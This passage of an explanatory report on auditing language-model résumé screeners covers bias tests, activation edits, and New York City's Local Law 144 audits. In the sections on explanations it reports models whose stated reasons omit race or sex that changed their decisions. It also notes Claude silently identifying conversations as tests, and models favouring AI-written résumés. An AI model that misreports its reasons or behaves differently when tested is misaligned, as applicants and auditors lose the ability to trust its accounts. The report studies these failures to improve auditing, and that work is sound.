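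Forced choices also made the best models' mistakes more alike. When Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had to pick someone, their errors coincided more than 75% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If one of these models wrongly ranks an applicant second, a different one used by another employer may therefore make the same mistake.

### Results on newer models

The newest models in that test came out in August 2025, and their developers have released stronger ones since. Roy and colleagues applied the method to the four open-weight models from their name test, all of which are more recent except GPT-OSS-120B. They asked for a shortlisting decision and, separately, a score from 0 to 100, repeating every request 20 times. The table shows the share of the 14 jobs in which the model became less favourable after the researchers removed one or three required qualifications.

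| Model | Shortlisted less often, 1 removed | Shortlisted less often, 3 removed | Lower score, 1 removed | Lower score, 3 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71% | 79% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50% | 86% | 79% | 100% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 7% | 36% | 86% | 93% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0% | 14% | 79% | 100% |

The scores responded to missing qualifications much more reliably than the decisions did. For a software engineering job, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the candidate lacked three required qualifications, but it shortlisted the candidate every time. An employer that used the scores with a cut-off of 70 would have rejected the weaker version. The table somewhat overstates how reliable the scores are, because it counts a fall of any size, and random variation alone could lower the average in up to half of the jobs.

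Roy and colleagues also asked the models directly whether each qualification was present in the résumé. MiniMax-M3 detected 26% of the removals, compared with 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Failing to detect that a skill is missing is a more basic failure than weighing it wrongly, and it would affect any criterion that depends on that skill.

When the models compared two résumés, all four picked the stronger one more often if it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked it less than half the time when it came first. Castleman and colleagues randomised the order of each pair, which stops position from favouring either candidate, but their averages could hide that some models are right mainly when the better résumé is in the favoured position.

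### Preferring résumés that the model wrote

Besides the listed qualifications, a model may respond to things that no employer asked it to consider, such as who or what wrote the résumé. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) started with 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools became common. They had nine models each write a new opening summary from the rest of the résumé. Each model then compared its own summary with the human-written one for the same person and chose which was stronger.

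The researchers report the difference between how often a model chose its own summary and how often it chose the human one. After they controlled for length, tone and other features of the writing, this gap was between 67 and 82 percentage points for the five larger models. GPT-4o had the largest gap, 82 points, which means it would choose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%.

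The models might prefer their own summaries because they write better ones. To check this, Xu and colleagues had 18 people judge some of the pairs without knowing who had written what. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own summaries even when the human judges preferred the human-written one. The preference also persisted when the models only polished the applicant's summary, which is probably closer to how people use these tools.

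The evidence that models favour *their own* writing is weaker than the evidence that they favour AI writing in general. GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own by 39 points, and Llama 3.3 70B had little preference either way. Only DeepSeek-V3 consistently preferred its own summaries after the statistical controls. Xu and colleagues could have separated a preference for a model's own writing from a preference for AI writing by having a model compare a human summary with one from a different AI model, but they did not. An applicant who writes her own résumé is at the same disadvantage in both cases.

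The effect is probably smaller in real screening than in the pairwise comparisons, which gave the models only about a paragraph of text, with no job advert or work history. In a simulation closer to practice, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B shortlisted four résumés from a pool of ten, which contained a human and an AI version for each of five candidates. Xu and colleagues report that the AI versions were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. These figures may be percentage-point differences, because they use "more likely" that way elsewhere.

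An instruction to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the text reduced the gap from 82 to 61 points for GPT-4o and from 79 to 30 for Llama 3.3 70B. Letting two very small models vote alongside the main one worked better for GPT-4o, reducing its gap to 30. But this may also weaken the main model's preference for the better-qualified applicant. If the two small models voted at random, they would outvote the main model a quarter of the time and halve any preference it had. An employer would need to measure the panel's criterion validity before adopting it.

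All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the size of the preference may well be different in current ones.

### Changing the university

In *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025) changed both the name and the university on real résumés. They replaced the original university with an Ivy League university, a historically Black college, a women's college or a lesser-known college. Twelve models scored each version from 1 to 10 on how well it suited a job, in 40 occupations.

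The researchers also knew which résumés had been labelled as good matches, so they could check how well each model identified them. They measured this with AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen match above a randomly chosen mismatch. Random guessing gives 0.5. Several early models, including the first two Llama generations, scored barely above that, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 reached about 0.9. Models that matched better generally showed less bias on names, so the low bias in these newer models was not a side effect of poor matching.

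The applicant's university still influenced some models. Llama 3.1 showed an effect of education in 40% of occupations, up from 20% for Llama 3. GPT-4o showed almost none.

The 40% is a share of occupations and does not measure the size of the effect. When Iso and colleagues averaged Llama 3.1's effects over groups of occupations, none exceeded 0.04 points on the ten-point scale, and historically Black colleges did very slightly better than the Ivy League. Effects in opposite directions may have cancelled out in those averages, but on this evidence the university would rarely change a decision. The comparison also mixes two criteria, because replacing Harvard with a historically Black college changes both the university's prestige and what the résumé suggests about the applicant's race.

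### Estimating many weights at once

Testing one attribute at a time is slow, and it can miss cases in which the effect of one attribute depends on another. A *factorial experiment* varies several attributes together and gives the model every combination. Suppose an auditor wants to know how a screener treats three things on the payroll clerk's résumé: her years of experience, a six-month employment gap and the reputation of her university. Two versions of each make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 résumés. These scores are invented:

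| Experience and gap | Well-known university | Lesser-known university |
|---|---|---|
| Five years, no gap | 80 | 76 |
| Five years, gap | 74 | 70 |
| One year, no gap | 62 | 58 |
| One year, gap | 48 | 44 |

The effect of an attribute is the average score of the four résumés that have it minus the average of the four that don't. For experience, this is

(80 + 76 + 74 + 70) ÷ 4 − (62 + 58 + 48 + 44) ÷ 4 = 75 − 53 = 22 points.

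The same calculation gives −10 points for the gap (59 against 69) and +4 for the well-known university (66 against 62). Each estimate uses all eight scores. The other attributes cancel out because they are equally common on both sides of the subtraction, which is rarely true of real applicants.

The average for the gap conceals a difference. With five years' experience, the gap costs 6 points, and with one year it costs 14. This is an *interaction*, and an auditor who had only edited the strongest résumé would have missed it. A regression finds all the weights in one step. If E, G and U are +1 for five years, a gap and a well-known university, and −1 otherwise, the scores fit

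score = 64 + 11E − 5G + 2U + 2EG

exactly. Each of the first three weights is half the effect calculated above, because moving from −1 to +1 is a change of two. Real scores would not fit perfectly, and the auditor would need more résumés to estimate the margin of error.

A factor that changes the score changes the decision only if it moves the applicant across the cut-off. With a cut-off of 70, all four experienced versions pass and all four inexperienced ones fail, so neither the gap nor the university affects the outcome. With a cut-off of 60, the inexperienced applicant from the well-known university passes or fails depending on the gap.

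Each attribute with two versions doubles the number of combinations, so testing every combination takes 1,024 résumés for ten attributes and more than a million for twenty. Auditors can instead test a balanced selection of the combinations, but they will miss some interactions between attributes. Either way, they learn only about the attributes they thought to vary.

In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) ran a full factorial experiment on this principle. The researchers, who work for the freelance marketplace Malt, paired each of 10,800 fictitious profiles of French software developers with each of 16 project descriptions. Gemini 2.0 Flash rated the chance of hiring on a ten-point scale, three times for each of the 172,800 combinations.

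Too little experience lowered a developer's score by 2.25 points, the largest penalty. Having no track record on the platform lowered it by 1.2 points, having very different skills by 0.7, and having a bachelor's degree instead of a master's by 0.06. The average effects of a woman's name and an Arabic man's name were 0.002 points or less and could easily be due to chance. On these profiles, a simple weighted sum of the attributes accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

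The projects offered €400 a day, and the model marked developers down for asking *less* than that as well as for asking more. The penalty for a low rate would probably surprise a client. Some recruiters may also read a low rate as a sign of inexperience, but the project descriptions didn't include any such criterion.

The interactions showed that Arabic names had small effects in opposite directions, which averaged to zero. When a profile fitted the project perfectly, an Arabic name lowered the score by 0.026 points. When the developer had too little experience, the penalty for that was 0.071 points smaller with an Arabic name, so the name raised the score by about 0.045 points. Differences this small would almost never change who gets hired. Hoffmann and colleagues also asked the model to rank profiles side by side, and demographic attributes then carried more weight.

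An estimate of how much each qualification matters applies only to one model and one kind of job. Roy and colleagues estimated this for each required qualification in a software engineering job. Removing the evidence of database skills from the résumé lowered its score by 19.6 points with GPT-OSS-120B and by 3.9 with both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra. Removing the evidence of automated testing lowered the score by 3.7 points with GPT-OSS-120B but raised it by 2.0 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The advert listed both skills as required and did not rank them, so how much each one counted depended on the model.

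## What the model's explanations and internal activity reveal

An auditor may need thousands of résumés to estimate a model's criteria from its scores, but can ask the model for its reasons in one request. If those reasons were reliable, the auditor could read the criteria from them, and the payroll clerk could learn why the screener rejected her.

An explanation is *faithful* if it names the factors that changed the output. A believable explanation can be unfaithful. Suppose the screener rejects the clerk and gives "limited experience with tax filings" as the reason. Her résumé may show little such experience, but her six-month employment gap may have caused the rejection. Roy and colleagues checked whether models' reasons agreed with the résumés, but they note that agreement does not show that a reason reflects the model's internal computation.

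### Testing a stated reason

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes *incomplete* explanations, which omit a factor that influenced the model's answer, from *unsound* ones, which cite a factor that had no influence. In the paper's example, a model chooses between two applicants for a nursing job, a compassionate 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman with good problem-solving skills. If the woman's age or sex affected the choice and the model mentions only her skills, the explanation is incomplete.

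An auditor can test for both failures by changing one feature and checking the decision and the explanation together. Here she removes the employment gap from the clerk's résumé:

| After removing the gap | The original explanation cited the gap | The original explanation did not cite the gap |
|---|---|---|
| The output changes | Consistent with a faithful explanation | Incomplete |
| The output stays the same | Possibly unsound | No sign that the gap mattered |

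The explanation in the bottom left is only "possibly" unsound because an applicant can fail for two reasons, either of which is enough for rejection. Removing one of them would then leave the decision unchanged, though it would usually change a score. The auditor also needs to rerun the model on the same unedited résumé to rule out random changes.

Castleman and colleagues found false claims of "better formatting" in explanations of choices between equally qualified applicants, which made those explanations unsound. The researchers noticed the claims while reading outputs and give no count, so it is unclear how common they are.

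The stated reason for a rejection is often that something is missing, and an auditor can test that reason by adding the missing information. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, ran this test on small open-weight models that answered questions about films and people by choosing among short profiles. About 32% of the models' specific complaints were false because the profile did contain the fact. When the fact was missing, Rastogi added either a sentence that supplied it or an irrelevant sentence of similar length, then repeated the question. The relevant sentence changed the choice significantly more often than the irrelevant one in one of three versions of the experiment, but the other two did not confirm the result. An auditor could run the same test on the complaint about tax filings.

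Sometimes the explanation and the score come from separate requests. Keita and colleagues requested salaries and recommendations separately. Changing the name, honorific and pronouns shifted the salaries that several models suggested, but rarely had a significant effect on the wording of the recommendations. The recommendations were not meant to explain the salaries, so this difference does not make them unfaithful. But if a screener produces its scores and summaries separately, a recruiter could read every summary and find no trace of a factor that changed the scores.

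### Realistic prompts and reasoning that omits race

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks tested eight models on 111 real information technology résumés. They changed the name on each résumé to suggest a Black or white man or woman, then asked each model whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, which ranged from a short reminder of the law to three paragraphs on fair hiring.

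The instructions seemed to work with a simple prompt, as the racial gap in interview rates was below 2 percentage points in all four open-weight models. The researchers then added details that an employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of company culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no.

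Asking the three commercial models to reason briefly before answering removed the measurable gap. The gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only candidates in the top 10%. For that test, the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. The largest gaps reached 12 points when averaged over the four instructions and 15 points with particular instructions.

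Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Meta's careers page includes passages about people from all backgrounds, which could have contributed to the gaps, but they remained about as large when Karvonen and Marks deleted those passages. An auditor who tested any of these models with a bare prompt could have concluded that the anti-bias instruction had eliminated the bias.

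The researchers also examined the commercial models' written reasoning in conditions where the decisions showed a significant gap. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no explanation that mentioned race or sex. The prompt had asked for only one or two sentences, which leaves little room for minor factors, but the longer reasoning of Claude 4 Sonnet gave the same result. In one test, this model selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 points more often. For 63 résumés, its decision depended on which version of the résumé it was given, and its reasoning did not acknowledge race or sex in any of these cases.

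One of those résumés described an IT specialist with a military background. Under the name Tamika Williams, Claude listed the government experience and the résumé's format as concerns, but called the skills transferable and recommended an interview. Under the name Todd Baker, it listed much the same strengths but gave the same two concerns as reasons for rejection. Either explanation would look reasonable to a recruiter who saw only that one.

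A rerun might also have reversed this decision, in which case the explanation omitted no hidden factor. The evidence that the reasoning left something out is the average gap. The anti-bias instructions may have contributed, since telling a model not to consider race may stop it from writing about race without stopping race from affecting its decision.

### Removing race and sex from the activations

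As a language model processes a résumé, each of its layers represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called an *activation*. Anyone with the model's weights can read and change these numbers. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond roughly to a direction among the activations, and that the activations for text with more of the concept lie further along it. Karvonen and Marks looked for directions linked to race and sex in four open-weight models.

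They first ran each model on short synthetic scenarios about people of different races and sexes. For race, they averaged the activations for the Black and the white versions, subtracted one average from the other, adjusted for how much each number normally varies, and scaled the result to a length of 1. Call this direction u. The product v·u, which multiplies matching entries and adds them up, measures how far an activation v lies along it. If b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions, the edit replaces each activation with

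v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

The edit gives every activation the same position b along the direction u and changes nothing at right angles to u. Suppose activations had only two numbers, u were (0.6, 0.8), and the groups' average positions along u were 5 and 1, so that b = 3. The activation (3, 4) has position 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, and the edit changes it to (1.8, 2.4), which has position 3. The activation (3, −1) has position 1 and becomes (4.2, 0.6), which also has position 3. The researchers made this edit for both race and sex, in every layer and at every position in the text.

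The edit cut the gaps in interview rates to less than 1 percentage point in most cases, and to no more than 2.5 points in any case. In another test, the résumés had no names, but the researchers added membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges, and the edit removed most of that gap too. The models had probably inferred race from the college, because a direction derived from other cues to race would be unlikely to remove a preference based only on the colleges' prestige.

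To check for side effects, Karvonen and Marks gave the edited models MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Scores fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. With the simple prompt, each model's average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points.

With the realistic prompt, Gemma-3 12B accepted 53.5% of candidates before the edit and 67.0% after it. The researchers attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but this increase looks too large for bias correction to be the main cause. Raising the acceptance rate of white candidates to that of Black candidates would lift the average by half the gap, or about 6 points at most, and the gaps between men and women were generally smaller. The edit probably also made this model more lenient with everyone. MMLU does not measure whether a model picks the better-qualified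 applicant, so an employer would need to test that again after an edit.

### Searching for factors nobody listed

Karvonen and Marks decided in advance to look for race and sex bias. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for factors that change a model's decisions but rarely appear in its reasoning. Their method needs only black-box access.

A language model reads 30 of the 1,336 résumés in the dataset, without seeing any decisions, and suggests features that might matter. For each feature, a model writes one version of a résumé that emphasises it and one that removes it. The model under test gives its reasoning and a decision on both. The researchers apply McNemar's test to the pairs with different decisions, and require stronger evidence the more features they test. Another model reads the reasoning in those pairs, and the researchers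 drop any feature it finds cited as a reason in more than 30% of them. Each remaining feature that is statistically significant counts as an unmentioned factor.

In one test, seven models evaluated applications for a software engineering job. Five models favoured women by 2.8 to 5.1 percentage points, and five favoured Black applicants by 2.7 to 5.1 points. QwQ-32B also advanced applicants 4 points more often when their résumés emphasised Spanish, although the job description did not mention languages. The models did openly discuss many other features that affected their decisions, such as international experience and how close the applicant lived.

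To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or penalise particular features without mentioning them. The method found 34 of these 40 planted biases. It also correctly excluded another 40 biases that they had told the model to state openly.

Under the 30% threshold, race can appear in the explanations for a quarter of a model's reversed decisions and still count as unmentioned. The method also counts a statement that race is irrelevant as a mention of race. One race-related feature came up in 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's ordinary responses, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's, and in a separate test on loans, Grok's responses described demographic details as irrelevant. If an explanation calls race irrelevant but race changed the decision, the explanation is false, and this method would not flag it.

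The individual effects also need some caution, because a third of those reported across the tests on hiring, loans and university admissions have 95% intervals that include zero. This is odd for effects that passed a stricter test, and may be due to how the researchers calculated the intervals. A more basic limit is that the method can test only the features that a model suggests. It could easily miss the line breaks in a PDF, which have changed rankings in other experiments.

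### How well explanations predict decisions

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, give explanations more credit. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a slightly different case. In their test, a second model sees a case, the first model's answer and a similar case, and predicts the first model's answer to the similar case. It does this once with the first model's explanation and once without. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

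gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain is 0.06 ÷ 0.20 = 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than other models' explanations of the same answers, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about their own criteria that an outsider lacks.

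In 5% to 15% of cases, the explanation led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. When the task was to predict income, a difference in education between the two cases made such failures about 1.4 times as likely, while a difference in sex or race had almost no effect. The cases covered subjects such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas, but none involved screening résumés, where education is often one of the main criteria.

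These gains are compatible with the omissions in the hiring studies. If race reverses 5% of a model's decisions, an explanation that covers everything else could predict the other 95% without mentioning race. An auditor can therefore use explanations to form hypotheses about a screener's main criteria and test them by editing résumés, but a factor's absence from the explanations isn't evidence that it has no effect.

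The hiring studies tested models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may mention more of the factors that affect their decisions, or fewer.

### Translating internal activity into text

An auditor who has the model's weights can examine its activations instead of relying on what it writes. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), mostly at Anthropic, describe a tool that turns activations into readable text. The researchers train two language models together. The first writes a short description of an activation, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The first model earns a higher reward when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original. After training, the rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

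The descriptions included facts that a model could infer from a conversation, such as a user's sex or occupation. They also indicated that Claude had identified some conversations as tests without saying so in its replies. Such a tool might show whether a résumé-screening model had inferred an applicant's sex from a club membership.

The descriptions can also contain false details. For a text about a dynasty, the tool might name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right, and that claims that recurred across neighbouring words were more reliable. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) warn in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* that incomplete or invented descriptions make such tools hard to trust.

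Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, presents the method as turning Claude's thoughts into text. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that successfully rebuilding an activation from its description shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation. The description can still be wrong about what the activation does, just as a library shelf mark can lead to the right book without describing its contents.

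*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the model writing the descriptions starts as a copy of the model under study and shares its assumptions. This is especially a problem for audits of bias. If a description of a nurse's résumé mentions a woman, that detail may have come from the activation, or the describing model may have added it because it associates nurses with women.

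*Activation oracles*, a related kind of tool, are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, note that the answers come with no measure of confidence. In their tests on recovering a secret word, accuracy improved when the oracle scored each answer on a list prepared in advance. An auditor asking about an applicant's gender could have the oracle score "man", "woman" and "no indication".

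Even an accurate description of an activation shows only that the model has certain information, not that the information affects the decision. To test for an effect, the auditor has to change the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this while Claude was writing a poem and was about to use "rabbit" as a rhyme. They rewrote the description to refer to a mouse, rebuilt activations from both descriptions, and added the difference to Claude's activation. The rhyme changed about half the time. An auditor could similarly change "woman" to "man" in a description and see whether the hiring decision changed, but no published study seems to have tried this on a résumé screener.

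### What the weights add, and who could grant access

A model's activations can reveal differences that do not show up in its decisions. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, studied three small open-weight models and found a direction in their activations that separates experts' statements from beginners'. Shifting Gemma-2-2B's activations towards the expert end raised its hiring rate on a set of IT résumés from 49.6% to 74.6%, and shifting them the other way lowered it to 24.8%. Demographic groups fell at different points along this direction, although hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups.

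That finding is a reason for more tests, but it does not show discrimination, because the decisions did not differ. The meaning of the direction is also uncertain, since rejected candidates in Llama-3-8B often lay further towards the expert end than accepted ones. Internal differences could still help an auditor decide which models to test under more realistic prompts. Karvonen and Marks saw a possible link between internal features related to race or sex and later bias, but they had too few models for a firm conclusion.

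A vendor that builds its screener on a model rented from OpenAI or Anthropic does not have the model's weights, so neither the vendor nor the employer can show them to an auditor. Karvonen and Marks faced the same obstacle and could edit only the open-weight models. The model's developer could analyse the activations itself and share the results without releasing the weights. It would need the vendor's prompt and the auditor's paired résumés to reproduce the screening task.

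If the screener uses an open-weight model, anyone who knows which model it is can download and study it without permission. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained versions of their tool for several such models. But if the vendor has trained the model further on its own data, only the vendor can provide the weights the screener uses.

Explaining one past rejection is even harder. Unless the screener saved the activations at the time, someone has to recreate them by running the same prompt and résumé through the same version of the model. For the payroll clerk, this would be possible only if the vendor had kept the prompt and the résumé text the parser extracted, and whoever holds the weights had kept that version.

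## The bias audits New York City requires

An outside researcher can rarely find out what happened to a company's real applicants. Since July 2023, New York City has made some employers publish a summary of those outcomes. *Local Law 144 of 2021* (New York City Council, 2021) allows an employer to screen applicants with an automated tool only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has posted the results on its website. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes the city as the first jurisdiction anywhere to require such audits of commercial systems.

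The law calls this yearly test a *bias audit*. At a minimum, the auditor must calculate how often the tool selects applicants of each sex and racial group, or gives them high scores. The auditor doesn't have to examine the model, the prompt or the reasons for any decision.

### Which screeners the law covers

The law applies to a tool that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence to issue a "simplified output", such as a score, a classification or a recommendation. It applies only if the employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, spelled out both conditions in its rules.

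The law covers a tool only if a computer at least partly determined which inputs matter and how much. A filter that rejects everyone with a six-month employment gap is therefore exempt if a person wrote it, even if it removes more applicants than the model does. A language model that scores résumés is almost certainly covered, because its training determined how it weighs the text.

Whether the law covers summaries is less certain. The rules define a simplified output as a prediction or classification, and they exclude software that only translates or transcribes text, so a neutral summary of a résumé may fall outside the law. A summary that ends by judging how well the applicant suits the job, like the ones Nghiem and colleagues studied, looks more like a recommendation.

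The department recognises three ways in which a tool can "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Its slides for auditors, New York City's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), illustrate each with résumé screening:

- The output is the only factor, as when software alone determines who gets an interview.
- The output counts for more than any other factor, as when software and recruiters both score applicants and the software's score has more weight.
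- The output overrules another decision, as when recruiters choose ten people to interview and the software then removes those who are not a "good fit".

An employer can avoid an audit by giving the model's score less weight than other ratings. If the model's score counts for 30% of an applicant's total and two recruiters' ratings count for 35% each, the tool seems to need no audit. The model would still largely determine the ranking if the recruiters gave most applicants similar ratings.

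The rules are also unclear about lists sorted by score. A recruiter who reads only the first 50 résumés may say that her own judgement decided whom to interview, but the score alone ruled out everyone further down. Employers decide for themselves whether the rules cover such a list, and Wright and colleagues point out that two employers using identical models can have different legal obligations.

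The law covers only jobs based at a New York City office at least part of the time and remote jobs tied to such an office. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), adds that the law protects only people who have applied for a specific job. A tool that searches a résumé database and selects people to invite to apply needs no audit.

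### What the employer must tell applicants

Employers must give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that they will use such a tool. The notice must list the "job qualifications and characteristics" that the tool will assess. A notice on the employer's careers page is enough, and it need not refer to a particular job. Applicants can ask for another selection process, but under the rules, this law doesn't require the employer to provide one.

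An applicant can also find out what type of data the tool uses, where the data come from and how long the employer keeps them. If she asks in writing, the employer has 30 days to answer.

If the payroll clerk had applied for a job in New York City, she might have learned that the tool assesses "relevant skills and experience" using the text of her résumé. She would have had no right under this law to her score, the cut-off or the reason for her rejection. The list of qualifications is the only disclosure about decision criteria that the law requires, and the auditor doesn't have to check that the tool uses those qualifications. A model may also respond to line breaks or writing style.

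### Auditors, fines and the absence of a pass mark

An auditor is not independent if it helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. It also cannot have a financial interest in the employer or vendor, or an employment relationship with either during the audit. The city doesn't approve or license auditors. A vendor can commission an audit of its own product and pass it on to customers, but the legal duty remains with the employer.

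These rules leave room for commercial pressure, since an auditor may want the client's business again next year. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) compared 13 audit reports from 2023 with the 2024 reports that followed them and found that almost all the clients had kept the same auditor. One auditor declared whether each tool had "passed" its standards, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. Readers have no way to check whether an auditor was lenient, and repeat business and good results don't show that it was.

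The fines are small for a large company. Davis Wright Tremaine (2022), a law firm, lists them as $375 for a first violation, $1,350 for a second and $1,500 for each one after that. Each day an employer uses a tool without a valid audit is a separate violation, and a missing notice is another. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark for bias audits. If an audit found that a tool advanced 60% of men and 10% of women, the employer could publish those figures and keep using the tool without breaking that law. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection says so, but adds that federal, state and city discrimination laws still apply. It refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

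Publishing a bad result can therefore expose an employer to a discrimination case that costs far more than the fine for publishing nothing. Wright and colleagues note that no federal agency has promised to protect employers from liability based on their own audits. This risk may have fallen since federal policy on adverse impact changed in 2025, but it has not disappeared.

### The calculation for tools that select

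If a tool decides who moves forward, or sorts applicants into groups such as "recommend" and "do not recommend", the auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio for each of the two sexes, each of seven racial and ethnic categories, and each of the 14 combinations of sex with race or ethnicity.

A worked example in *The Rules of the City of New York* imagines a tool that screens résumés for several employers. These are four of its rows, two from the comparison by race and two from the comparison by race and sex:

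| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 44% | 0.84 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

The ratio for Black applicants passes the four-fifths rule, but chance would rarely produce a gap this large between groups of this size (z is about 2.6). The ratio for the 17 Native American women fails the rule, but that difference could easily be due to chance (z is about 0.9), and selecting one more of them would have raised their ratio to 0.90.

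The rules don't require a significance test, so a published summary may not show whether a difference in rates between groups could plausibly be due to chance. Readers can run the test themselves, because the summary must give the number of applicants and the rate for every group.

The auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain the omission and still publish the group's size and rate. In the city's example, the 17 women make up 0.7% of the applicants, so an auditor could omit the only ratio below 0.8.

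### The calculation for tools that score

Many screeners give each applicant a score and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these tools, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample, the value that splits the applicants into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring half. The calculation is then

scoring rate = people in the group who score above the median ÷ all people in the group

impact ratio = the group's scoring rate ÷ the highest scoring rate of any group

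This measures what would happen if the employer advanced the top half of its applicants. Employers with thousands of applications usually advance far fewer.

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for a job, and 520 from A and 480 from B score above the median. The scoring rates are 52% and 48%, so the audit reports an impact ratio of 0.48 ÷ 0.52 = 0.92. The employer then interviews the 100 people with the highest scores, and 70 of them are from group A. The selection rates are 7% and 3%, and the impact ratio is 0.43.

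It takes only a modest difference between the groups to produce these figures. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, group A could average 60.6 points with a standard deviation of 12, and group B 59.5 points with a standard deviation of 10. The averages are about a point apart, but A's scores are more spread out, so A has more people at the very top. It also has more people at the very bottom. An employer that rejected only the lowest-scoring 200 would therefore slightly favour group B:

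| Whom the employer advances | From group A | From group B | Impact ratio | Group with the lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 70 | 30 | 0.43 | B |
| Top 1,000, as the audit assumes | 520 | 480 | 0.92 | B |
| All but the bottom 200 | 888 | 912 | 0.97 | A |

All three rows come from the same scores. The ratings that Gaebler and colleagues collected for real teaching applicants also favoured different groups at different cut-offs.

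Tied scores cause another problem, especially when a language model tends to give round scores. The rules count only people *above* the median. If 30% of applicants score below 70, half score exactly 70 and 20% score higher, the median is 70 and only the top 20% count. The audit then measures a much stricter cut-off than its description suggests.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report disparities across the whole range of scores and document the cut-offs that employers set. A vendor that commissions one audit for many customers might not know all of those cut-offs, and the rules don't require it to collect them.

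### Whose applicants the audit describes

Gerchick and colleagues collected every bias audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports from 31 employers and vendors, counting the results for one tool and one position as one audit. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection. Some organisations had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which erased the earlier results.

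The audits must use *historical data*, meaning records from the tool's use on real applicants, if enough are available. An auditor can combine records from several employers, and each employer can rely on the combined audit if it contributed data or had never used the tool.

The rules set no minimum for how much data an employer must contribute to a shared audit, and the employers need not have used the tool for the same kind of job. A company that supplied 1% of the records can publish the same ratios as the company that supplied most of them. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much data an employer had contributed to its audit. Combining data from different employers or jobs can also hide a disparity that exists in only one of them.

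The researchers found signs of this sharing in audits that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted for tools from the vendor HireVue. The audits seemed to include some of the same underlying results. The rules permit this, but an applicant to one of these companies could easily assume that the figures described that company's own hiring.

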